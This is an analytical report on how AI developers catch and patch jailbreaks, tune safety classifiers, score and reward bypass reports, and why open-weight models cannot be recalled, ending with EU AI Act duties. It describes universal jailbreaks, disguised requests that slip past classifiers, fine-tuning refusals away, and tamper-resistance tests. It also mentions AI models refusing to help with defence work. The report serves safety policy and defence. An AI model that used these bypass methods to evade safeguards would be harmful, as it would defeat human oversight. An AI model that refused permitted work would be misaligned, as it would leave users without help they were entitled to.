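Developers need to test safeguards on attacks that weren't in the training data. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes splitting about 16,000 attack prompts by date, training a classifier on variations of the earlier half, and testing it on the later half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. But the share of biology questions wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A developer that tested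 only ordinary chat could easily miss this increase, because few ordinary users ask such questions.

The new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to build and one to two hours to evaluate, but putting a new classifier into service could take days. A cautious developer may first run it in a shadow deployment, on live traffic but without blocking anything, to count how many requests it would refuse. In 2024, Anthropic planned to keep the ability to reinforce the limits through the model's prompt when a patch can't go in at once.

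### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a model receives one million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and the developer is choosing between two thresholds for the same classifier:

| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 80 | 95 |
| Harmful requests missed | 20 | 5 |
| Harmless requests wrongly blocked | 500 (0.05%) | 9,999 (1%) |
| Harmful share of all blocked requests | 14% | 0.9% |

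The strict threshold stops 15 more harmful requests but wrongly blocks 9,499 more harmless ones, or about 633 for each extra harmful request stopped. It is the better choice if missing one harmful request is worse than wrongly blocking 633 harmless ones. That is probably true of requests that could help someone make a biological weapon, but probably not of requests for a crude computer virus. Routing requests to a weaker model strengthens the case for the strict threshold, because each wrongful block then does less damage.

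Even at the lenient threshold, about six in seven blocked requests are harmless, because harmful requests are so rare. A single block is therefore poor grounds for banning a customer.

The table doesn't show who sends the missed requests. Twenty people who each get one answer may not be able to do much, but one attacker who has found a reliable way past the classifier and gets all 20 may have most of a plan. Anthropic expects that a novice making a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. This is why developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a dangerous field.

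### Anthropic's safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately made the model's classifiers strict enough to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this range of requests the safety margin. Many jailbreaks shift the classifier's boundary only a little, so if the margin is wide, they give an attacker access to more harmless material but not to the dangerous material.

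For hacking, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. It aims to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that both attackers and defenders do, such as developing exploits. It allows many requests for lower-risk work that both groups do, but blocks a large fraction of them as part of the safety margin. Ordinary defensive work, such as debugging, should get through, though the safety margin blocks some of it too. At launch, the classifiers for all subjects together triggered in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions. Anthropic's patch later in June increased the blocking of harmless coding requests.

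The margin depends on the accuracy of the capability assessment. Anthropic counts finding a software flaw as lower-risk if other widely available models can find it, and as high-risk if they can't. If Anthropic underestimated Fable 5's ability to find flaws, it would treat some dangerous requests as nearly harmless.

Anthropic set an even wider margin for biology. It had long blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but by June 2026 it was no longer certain that this was enough, because it was concerned about well-resourced attackers and its models had become better at real scientific tasks. It therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, so students and doctors with biology questions also got the weaker model.

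On 7 August Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's block on biology requests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes several weeks of work in which staff rewrote the rules to spell out which harmless uses are exempt, consulted internal and external experts, produced new training data, then retrained and checked the classifier. In testing, the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Fable 5 now answers far more questions about lab results and symptoms, but still sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Claude Opus 5.

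Anthropic said the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful content, but it didn't publish a figure for harmful requests missed. The 85% drop in wrongly blocked requests could come from a classifier that is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, as Anthropic says, or partly from a more lenient threshold. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

Starting with broad restrictions and narrowing them later would also suit a model already in use that proves more capable than assessed. With a suitable classifier, the water company developer could block nearly all requests about network intrusion at first, then restore access for harmless work over the following weeks.

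### What classifiers cost and catch

Classifiers have become much cheaper. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that they added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. They also raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which is about 19 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues later compared four systems, with costs relative to the first one in the table and not to the model:

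| System | Relative cost | Real requests refused | Serious bypasses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Two-stage system with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The probe is a simple formula applied to activations that the model computes anyway, so it can score every exchange with almost no extra computation. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system with the probe in a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed about 5.5% of requests to a full classifier, and together they would have refused 0.05% of all requests.

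The evidence that the newest system is harder to bypass is weaker than the evidence that it costs less to run. Even if it were no more robust than the separate classifiers, there would be about a 12% chance that testers found no more than one serious bypass in 198,000 attempts. With substantial effort and automated tools, expert testers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system that lacked the probe.

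Disguising a request to get past a classifier can make the model less useful to an attacker. Cunningham and colleagues disguised science questions for Claude Opus 4 in two ways, and its score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one disguise and 32.3% with the other. The gap between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's performance less.

OpenAI tested its monitoring for GPT-5.6 on deliberately difficult cases. The monitoring caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the hacking cases. These figures probably understate its everyday performance, because real traffic is mostly easier to judge. However, a determined attacker would try to create difficult cases.

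### Scoring and fixing reported bypasses

A developer with many reports has to decide which to fix first. Anthropic has drafted a severity score for jailbreaks that help with hacking, and is refining it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It asks four questions:

- Capability gain: how far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- Breadth: how many kinds of target or task does it work on?
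- Ease of weaponization: how much effort and skill with AI does it take to produce a working attack?
- Discoverability: how easily can an attacker obtain the technique?

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets level 0 regardless of the other answers. Staff can raise the calculated level but can't lower it.

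Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone knew about it would have been severe. The same jailbreak would get level 0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero for discoverability. This makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but someone else may find the technique a day later. In tests of GPT-5.6, the UK AI Security Institute often developed universal jailbreaks for hacking within hours, although OpenAI had given the testers more information about the safeguards than a real attacker would have.

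The score also doesn't cover the hobbyist's agent program, which makes the model more capable without bypassing any safeguards. A developer that sorted all its incoming reports by jailbreak severity could give a report of this program no priority.

Bounties are meant to get jailbreaks reported before attackers use them. In 2025, Anthropic paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks of the classifiers it uses to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A skilled tester who needed 50 hours to earn the top bounty would make $520 an hour. Anthropic also planned to watch black markets for signs that a jailbreak was worth more there. In mid-2026, it opened a separate programme for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking.

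An unclaimed bounty gives only modest reassurance that a model's safeguards will hold. Anthropic says bounty hunters spent more than 1,000 hours before Fable 5's launch without finding a universal jailbreak, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

A developer also needs to decide quickly how urgent each report is. On 30 June, Anthropic said it was creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promised to start preliminary measures as soon as it had confirmed their severity. Round-the-clock monitoring does not commit Anthropic to reaching a decision within 24 hours. A deadline for reproducing and scoring each report would be easier for outsiders to check.

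Fixing jailbreaks faster reduces the time a model is exposed. If a new public jailbreak appears every 40 days and takes five days to fix, the model is exposed roughly 12.5% of the time. Fixing it in two days cuts this to 5%. In May 2025, Anthropic expected highly effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available on 10–20% of days or fewer.

Quick triage can't make up for slow detection, though. In April 2026, an outside tip revealed that a few contractors were using Anthropic's models for unauthorised purposes. One of the models, Mythos Preview, was running without its biological classifiers. Constantin reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the contractors' access route had been open for several weeks.

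### The precaution with Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. It had not established that the model needed them, but could not rule it out. The safeguards are meant for models that can significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some proxy tasks, and some outside testers said it behaved differently from any model they had tested.

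Anthropic ran live classifiers on Opus 4, monitored stored conversations, offered a bounty for universal jailbreaks, and set up a process for retraining the classifiers quickly. It also hired outside firms to search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and tightened the security around the model's weights. It could exempt vetted customers from some of the blocking. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold was broader. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

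This was a good way to handle an inconclusive capability assessment. Anthropic could do it because, after releasing its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it had decided to have stronger protections ready for the next one. A developer that becomes similarly unsure about a model already in use may have no such protections ready.

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time without the new protections, because its results did not approach the threshold. If that judgment was wrong, anyone could use a dangerous model with only the older, lighter safeguards.

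### Whether patching is enough

One could argue that developers needn't worry much about re-assessing old models if they patch safeguards quickly. Patches can be ready within hours, and a patch against one kind of jailbreak can help against others. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on a set of hacking tasks, using the best universal jailbreak that its automated search had found. With no blocking, the jailbroken model solved 83% of the tasks. Early safeguards cut that to 10%, and further fixes cut it to zero.

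Those fixes applied to one known attack. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its tests of the same model, and expected more even after OpenAI worked to fix the ones it reported. Patching probably makes each new jailbreak harder to find, but it doesn't remove them all.

The argument fails more badly when the capability assessment was wrong, because there may be no safeguard to patch. In June 2026, Anthropic noted that Claude Opus 4.6 had no safeguards that block hacking requests. If a new agent program made Opus 4.6 dangerously good at hacking, Anthropic would need to add a classifier for the first time, and building a strong one takes much longer than patching. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a limited group in April 2026 while it improved its safeguards, and released Fable 5 to the public in June. In the last month, it doubled the number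 of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards.

A developer might be able to reuse a classifier from another model. Before launching Opus 4, Anthropic had bug bounty participants attack its new classifiers on Sonnet 3.7, a model already in use. Fable 5's hacking classifiers could presumably guard Opus 4.6 in the same way. Classifiers that read only text should transfer fairly easily, but those that use a model's activations need separate training for each model.

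A developer could prepare for this by running its newest classifiers in shadow mode (without blocking requests) on every older model that lacks them. It would then know how many requests each classifier would block, and could turn on blocking soon after a bad test result. If the danger was one that nobody expected, no classifier for it would exist, and the developer would have to restrict or withdraw the model while it built one.

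## Why published model weights cannot be recalled

Bans, rollbacks and new classifiers depend on the developer controlling the computers that run the model. Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it on their own machine or on rented servers without contacting the developer again. O'Brien and colleagues left models with downloadable weights out of their response plan because they considered its restrictions largely unenforceable in those cases.

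Suppose the water company developer had published its model's weights. The hobbyist's agent program would still appear five months later, and the developer could still confirm that the model now breaks in on 9 of 20 attempts. But the developer could do very little about the copies other people already had.

### What each response relies on

An account ban works because every request to a closed model reaches the developer's servers with an account attached. A request to a downloaded model never leaves the user's system, so the developer has no account to ban and no conversation to check later.

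Rollback and withdrawal work because the developer controls which weights are used to answer a request. Published weights are just files of numbers. Only the software that runs them could check for an update or block their use, and the user chooses that software.

A developer can publish a classifier along with the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that users can trivially disable it. Refusal training is harder to disable because it is part of the weights, but users can fine-tune it away. People have already made thousands of open text models without refusals.

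| Response | What it relies on in closed deployment | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting users or uses | Requests pass through the developer's servers | Requests stay on the user's system |
| Rollback or withdrawal | The developer chooses which weights to run | Each holder of a copy chooses |
| Adding a classifier | Users can reach the model only through it | Users can leave it out |
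| Refusal training | Users can't freely change the weights | Users can fine-tune the refusals away |
| Monitoring | The developer stores conversations | The developer never sees them |
| Re-testing | The developer has the weights | Still possible, but can't cover every modified version |

The developer of an open model can still learn that its assessment was wrong, but it cannot recall the model. OpenAI returned GPT-4o to an earlier version within days in April 2025, but it cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model it released that August. According to *Open Technical Problems*, people were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face alone.

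### Two models that stayed in circulation

Microsoft researchers published a language model called WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024 and deleted it a few hours later because they had forgotten to run a required test for toxicity (abusive or hateful output). The team apologised the next day, in a post quoted by Android Authority, and said it was unfamiliar with the new release process. By then several people had downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*.

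OctoAI, a company that ran open models for customers, kept offering WizardLM-2 under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned". It also arranged the missing toxicity test. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* gives the model a score of 98.33, compared with 89.46 for the model Microsoft had started from (higher is better). OctoAI had a commercial interest in a good result, but the copies probably did little harm. One copy was still available in July 2026, more than two years after the deletion, when its Hugging Face page, *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, showed 9,808 downloads in the past month.

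Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that the company Runway released in 2022, is a more serious case. Stanford researchers found that a database used to train such models contained links to images of child sexual abuse. They also identified an older version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for making explicit images. Runway removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face in late August 2024. It described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

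People downloaded the model more than 6 million times from Hugging Face in the month before its removal, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), an article by safety experts who had pressed for the removal. The model was still available on Civitai, another hosting site, along with hundreds of models derived from it. Users also put copies back on Hugging Face, including one whose page, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, describes it as an archival re-upload. In November 2025, Hugging Face listed another copy with 2.36 million downloads, a figure the site normally counts over the past month. If this figure also covers one month, downloads had fallen by only about 60% after Runway's removal of the model and 15 months of competition from newer ones.

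Neither company was responding to a new capability assessment. But copies of a model that turned out to be good at hacking would spread in the same way, and attackers would have more reason to keep them.

### What a developer can still do

The developer can ask hosting sites to take the model down. Removal makes the model harder to find, which may be enough to stop a casual user. But hosts don't always act quickly. When Hugging Face received a takedown request over Stable Diffusion 1.5, its staff marked the page as disputed and waited for a formal legal request, as the site's *Legal issue(s)* discussion shows.

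Users can also move a model from one host to another. When Civitai decided to ban models that imitate real people, it gave the models' creators time before removing the models. Users organised an archiving effort and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The main hosts should probably act together to remove a dangerous model, without giving notice. Researchers have developed ways to tell from a model's weights which other model it came from. These methods could help hosts find renamed copies, but not copies on private servers.

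Licence terms do little to stop attackers, who won't obey them. A licence could let the developer require law-abiding companies to stop using a model, but many licences don't. For example, Microsoft released WizardLM-2 under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that grants permanent rights to use and share the files. Even where the law lets regulators order a recall, they still have to deal with the same scattered copies.

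A developer can publish a safer successor, but nobody has to adopt it. Stability AI paid for the computing used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5. It released later versions itself and says it added strong safeguards to them. In August 2024, version 1.5 was still the most popular image generator on Hugging Face.

Strengthening the targets may be the most useful remaining response. The developer in the water company example could warn utilities, give them the hobbyist's program, and help them fix the weaknesses it exploits. These fixes would also protect the utilities from other models with the same ability. But a utility may need months to replace old equipment, and the developer doesn't know how many attackers already have the model.

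### Chinese open models in American companies

A recall also has to reach legitimate users, and a developer may not know who they are. A report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a House committee on China examined how American companies use Chinese open models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

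Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. If Alibaba discovered that a Qwen model was dangerous, it could not learn from its customer records that it should contact Airbnb. The committees also found that companies can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin, so some businesses may not know that they use it.

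Companies that know they use the model would need time to replace it. DoorDash estimated six months for one model that is part of a larger system. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports the committees' warning that removing Chinese models later could take several years and cost taxpayers billions. That estimate is based on a comparison with Huawei's network equipment, which seems imperfect. Someone has to visit a radio tower to replace a Huawei part, while a company can change models from its own offices, though it then has to test everything that depended on the old one.

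Governments do test these models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It found the model about eight months behind the best American models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. NIST records that CAISI also assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu had released with open weights on 16 June.

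When CAISI tested another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, it also looked at how widely the model had spread. A month after release, Hugging Face users had downloaded it less than 5% as often as gpt-oss at the same age, according to NIST. The model was weaker than leading American ones at hacking and programming tasks but better than earlier open models. Defenders can use results like these to decide what to prepare for and how urgently. But if CAISI finds a dangerous ability after the weights are public, the developer can't recall them.

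### Testing for the worst case before release

The developer of an open model therefore has to find out before release what attackers could turn it into. OpenAI tried to do this for gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not train such a model from scratch but could train a published one much further.

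The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its other abilities. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser and expert data, and another on 264 capture-the-flag exercises, with a command line and a browser.

They compared the results with those of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its High threshold in both areas. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, then a leading open model. The version modified for hacking still scored below o3. All the models failed every attempt to attack five practice networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss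 would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking exercise to solve 75% of them at least once.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports the Safety Advisory Group's conclusion that the model did not reach High in either area even after this training. OpenAI published the weights. According to *Open Technical Problems*, there is no other leading open model whose developer is known to have reported such fine-tuning tests before release.

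Wallace and colleagues used simple agent programs and acknowledged that programs which keep track of progress and delegate tasks might do better. This is the study's weakest point, and it matters in the water company example because the hobbyist's program keeps running notes. A million-dollar fine-tuning budget doesn't help much if the model needs a better program that someone will write next year.

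A developer could allow for this with a larger capability margin. By the earlier formula, the longest safe gap between tests is the model's distance below the threshold divided by its monthly gain from better elicitation. For an open model, that gap has to cover the rest of the time people will use it, because the developer can't act on a later test. If people use the model for 24 months and it gains 2.5 points a month, it has to start 60 points below the threshold. If the threshold is 50%, even a model that scored zero wouldn't have enough margin. Gains would probably slow down over two years, which would reduce the margin needed. But a 15-point margin, which is enough at that rate for a closed model tested every six months, could easily be too small for an open one.

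### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Another option is to prevent the model from learning the dangerous material. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had not had the same reduction, and found no clear effect on gpt-oss's biology scores.

Stricter filtering has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) from scratch. Their strong filter removed every training document that contained at least two terms from a list linked to biological threats, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. A second version used a classifier late in training to put harmless documents back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing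 used for training, and the filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

The team then tried to teach the missing biology back to the filtered models. The models still resisted after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, whereas fine-tuning had generally undone earlier defences within a few hundred steps. This is a large improvement, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two advanced chips. At $3 per chip-hour, it would cost roughly $100, one ten-thousandth of what Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker could spend.

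Attackers can also give a filtered model the knowledge it lacks. When O'Brien, Casper and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered models answered well. They reduced this problem with circuit breaking, a training method that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. They note that someone who can find the right passage may not need the model much, which makes the weakness less serious for simple facts than for complicated work.

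Newer evidence is mixed. In October 2026, UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* reported on protein models, which are usually smaller than language models and trained mainly on biological data. Filtering left other abilities largely intact, but fine-tuning could sometimes restore the removed ability. Filtering may not be practical for hacking, because fixing software flaws requires knowledge of them. The water company developer could hardly remove the dangerous knowledge without making the model worse at ordinary security work.

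### Training a model to resist changes

Some researchers instead try to make refusals survive fine-tuning. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models against nine kinds of tampering. Five of the models were versions of the same Llama model that other researchers had strengthened against tampering. For each model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the one that did the most damage without lowering a general-knowledge score by more than 10%. They set that limit because a model that agrees to everything but has lost its abilities isn't much help to an attacker.

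The researchers scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly the model answered harmful requests. For every model, including the five strengthened ones, at least one attack produced a score above 0.74. The 21 models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the test measured willingness to answer more than dangerous ability. Still, a developer shouldn't count on a published model to keep refusing harmful requests. *Open Technical Problems* adds that even if a model can resist thousands of training steps, an attacker may need only minutes and tens of dollars to run that many.

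These results also depend on who does the testing. Developers of defences often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning examples or more, while outside testers usually break the same kinds of defence within several hundred steps. A developer should have outsiders attack such a defence before relying on it to justify publishing a model.

### Publishing in stages

A developer that offers a model through an API before publishing the weights can still restrict or withdraw the model until the weights are published. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported British and American testers' findings on the model's hacking ability, while Moonshot could still change its plans.

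Eleven days is enough to run existing tests, but the hobbyist's program took five months to appear. A six-month testing period would have been long enough to catch it, but the developer would also need to let outsiders fine-tune the model and connect it to their own programs during that time, since they will do both once they have the weights.

Developers could also publish only part of a model and keep the remaining layers on their servers, so that every use still needs their cooperation. This slows the model down because the two parts must exchange data for each token. An attacker may be able to reconstruct the missing part, which is easy for small portions according to *Open Technical Problems*. Another method locks a model to approved hardware, and a third lets it run only in encrypted form. Encryption currently works for models with tens of millions of parameters, which are thousands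 of times smaller than the leading ones.

### How long people are exposed

An invented calculation shows what the ability to withdraw a model could be worth. Suppose the hobbyist's program leads to one unit of harm for every month that attackers can use it with the model. If the model is closed, the developer needs two months to notice and half a month to respond. If it is open, attackers can use it for the rest of its useful life, which might be 24 months. Then

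closed exposure = 1 × (2 + 0.5) = 2.5 units

open exposure = 1 × 24 = 24 units

The open model does 9.6 times as much harm. Twenty-four months is a guess, but people were still downloading WizardLM-2 more than two years after Microsoft deleted it. The monthly harm probably differs between the two cases, because a closed model's safeguards stop some attacks even before the developer knows about the problem, and users of a large open model need expensive chips to run it.

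The calculation leaves out a more important point. Withdrawing a closed model helps only until attackers can get an equally capable open one. If that happens L months after the hobbyist publishes the program, and the closed model has the same 24 months of useful life left, withdrawal prevents L − 2.5 units of harm:

| When an equally capable open model appears | Harm prevented by withdrawal |
|---|---|
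| After 24 months or more | 21.5 units |
| After 8 months | 5.5 units |
| After 3 months | 0.5 units |

The last row may be the most realistic. If open models are eight months behind, as CAISI found for DeepSeek V4 Pro, one will match the water company developer's model eight months after its release. The hobbyist's program appears at month five, which leaves only three months in which withdrawing the model could help. For hacking, the gap may be smaller. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that in September 2026 an American developer judged Zhipu's newest open model comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete attacks. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. With a five-month gap, a comparable open model would already be available when the hobbyist's program appeared, so withdrawal would prevent nothing. Weaker models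 may also be enough for some tasks, as they were for the findings reported about Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

This is a strong reason to expect little from withdrawal, but withdrawal can still help. The gap averages eight months but can be much longer for particular abilities, and even a few extra weeks may let a software maker finish a repair. The gap also depends on what other developers publish, so each capable open release makes every closed developer's emergency plans less useful.

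### The case for publishing anyway

Supporters of open models can use the same calculation. If another developer would publish an equally capable model in eight months, publishing now adds eight months of exposure, not 24. Under this marginal-risk argument, a developer should count only the harm its release adds to what people could do anyway. Wallace and colleagues relied partly on this argument. They found that on most biology tests some existing open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, although they hadn't given the rival models the same extra training.

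The argument has a weakness when many developers use it. Suppose open models succeed at a dangerous task 5% of the time, and each of the next 12 releases raises the rate by 3 points. Every developer can truthfully say its own model added little, but the rate reaches 41%. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend also considering the absolute level of risk. A fixed capability threshold takes that level into account, as long as developers don't raise the threshold whenever someone else publishes a model above it.

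Outside scrutiny is a stronger reason to publish. Researchers used DeepSeek R1, for example, for independent safety research on a model close to the leading ones. Anyone with the weights can repeat a test on exactly the same model years later. Charnock and colleagues found that outsiders can't count on this with closed models. More testers may also discover an underestimated ability sooner, but by then nobody can recall the open model, so the finding mainly helps defenders and the developers of similar closed models.

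Companies also gain independence from their supplier. Airbnb can keep using its version of Qwen whatever Alibaba decides, and the House committees acknowledge that running the model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. In July 2026, Hugging Face defended itself with an open Chinese model after Anthropic's models had refused to help. Attackers gain the same independence, so they can keep using a model even when its supplier has good reason to restrict or withdraw it.

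A closed model's abilities can also spread without publication. Someone may steal the weights, and the House committees say federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities. The 2.5 months in the calculation could therefore be too optimistic. But a thief has to defeat the developer's security, and copying abilities from outputs takes work and may capture only some of them, whereas publication gives everyone the complete model on the first day.

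A developer that wants the benefits of openness could keep its model behind an API for a year and publish the weights once comparable open models exist. Outsiders would have had time to find better ways of using the model, and its release would add less risk. But researchers and businesses would have to wait for the weights, and by then the model would no longer be among the best.

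## Duties and recall powers under the EU AI Act

A developer that has not released a model's weights can withdraw the model if it proves dangerous, but may not want to. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to keep assessing them after release. It also gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, powers that range from demanding documents to requesting a recall. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. By 6 December, it had not publicly ordered any company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

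### What Article 55 requires

The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose AI apply to systemic-risk models, whose capabilities or reach could lead to large-scale harm. The law presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold now under review according to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

The legal text, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 55*, requires developers of these models to test them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using the models, and must track and report serious incidents. The duty to assess and reduce risks covers use, so it continues after release, but Article 55 sets no schedule for re-testing.

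Most of the detail is in a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), which has a chapter on safety and security that sets out how a developer can meet its duties under Article 55. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and Meta as the most prominent company that did not sign.

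Developers can legally decline to sign the Code, and signing it doesn't conclusively prove compliance. Under *Article 55*, a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Meta, for example, could propose its own schedule for re-testing deployed models but would have to persuade the Commission that the schedule was good enough. Christoph notes that the Commission has told companies outside the Code to expect more requests for information and to answer them in more detail.

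### Testing and monitoring after release

Signatories to the Code must write a framework that sets trigger points for running lighter tests throughout a model's life. Trigger points may be based on time, the computing power used to train or run the model, who has access to it, or which tools it can use. These tests can be automated and needn't meet the Code's full standards. If the results are worrying, the signatory must test more thoroughly or repeat the whole risk assessment.

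Developers choose their own trigger points, so they have much the same discretion as under their own safety policies. But they must justify their choices to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They must give the Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of approving it, and review the framework at least once a year after putting a model on the market.

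Signatories must also monitor what people do with a released model. Samwald and colleagues suggest bug bounties, public leaderboards, and searches of software repositories, known malware and online forums. In the water company example, a search of software repositories could find the hobbyist's agent program within days of its publication. But a developer may choose other methods and might hear about the program much later.

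The Code could also help outside testers, who, according to Charnock and colleagues, often have only the commercial version of a model. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions of their models, including the one with the fewest safeguards. They normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. A hobbyist probably wouldn't qualify, but a university laboratory might, and it could then run the hobbyist's program on a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

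### When a developer has to redo its assessment

By the time a signatory puts a model on the market, it must normally give the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the risks are acceptable. The report must include the foreseeable conditions under which this reasoning would no longer hold. In the earlier worked example, one condition could be that a public agent program solves more than 35% of the hacking tasks. The report must also describe a capability margin that allows for later improvements and for weak elicitation in the original tests.

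If a developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its reasoning, it must carry out a full assessment again and update the report. It can keep any parts of the old assessment that still hold. The Code gives these examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions listed in the report has come true.
- The model's capabilities, behaviour or tools have changed or will change materially.
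- People are using the model in materially different ways.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New developments, such as better evaluation methods, suggest that the old assessment is materially inaccurate.

The last of these covers the hobbyist's program, even though the developer hasn't changed its model. The Code is stronger on this point than the 2025 frameworks of Google DeepMind and Amazon.

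The Code is weaker on timing. If a developer plans to change its model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. But if it discovers that an existing model is more capable than it thought, it need only update its report within "a reasonable amount of time". An appendix suggests that evaluators should have at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so careful testing alone could take a month. It also requires elicitation at least as good as the relevant attackers could manage, so evaluators couldn't just rerun the old test with the old agent program.

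Signatories also have to update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model's capabilities, behaviour and tools haven't changed since the last report, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is no more dangerous than one they have already assessed.

The Code's glossary defines elicitation as work to "systematically enhance a model's capabilities", which suggests that a better agent program changes what a model can do, even if its weights stay the same. A developer could still argue that unchanged weights mean unchanged capabilities, and so skip the update in the cases where a scheduled check would be most useful. The AI Office could settle the matter by stating in guidance that a better agent program does change a model's capabilities.

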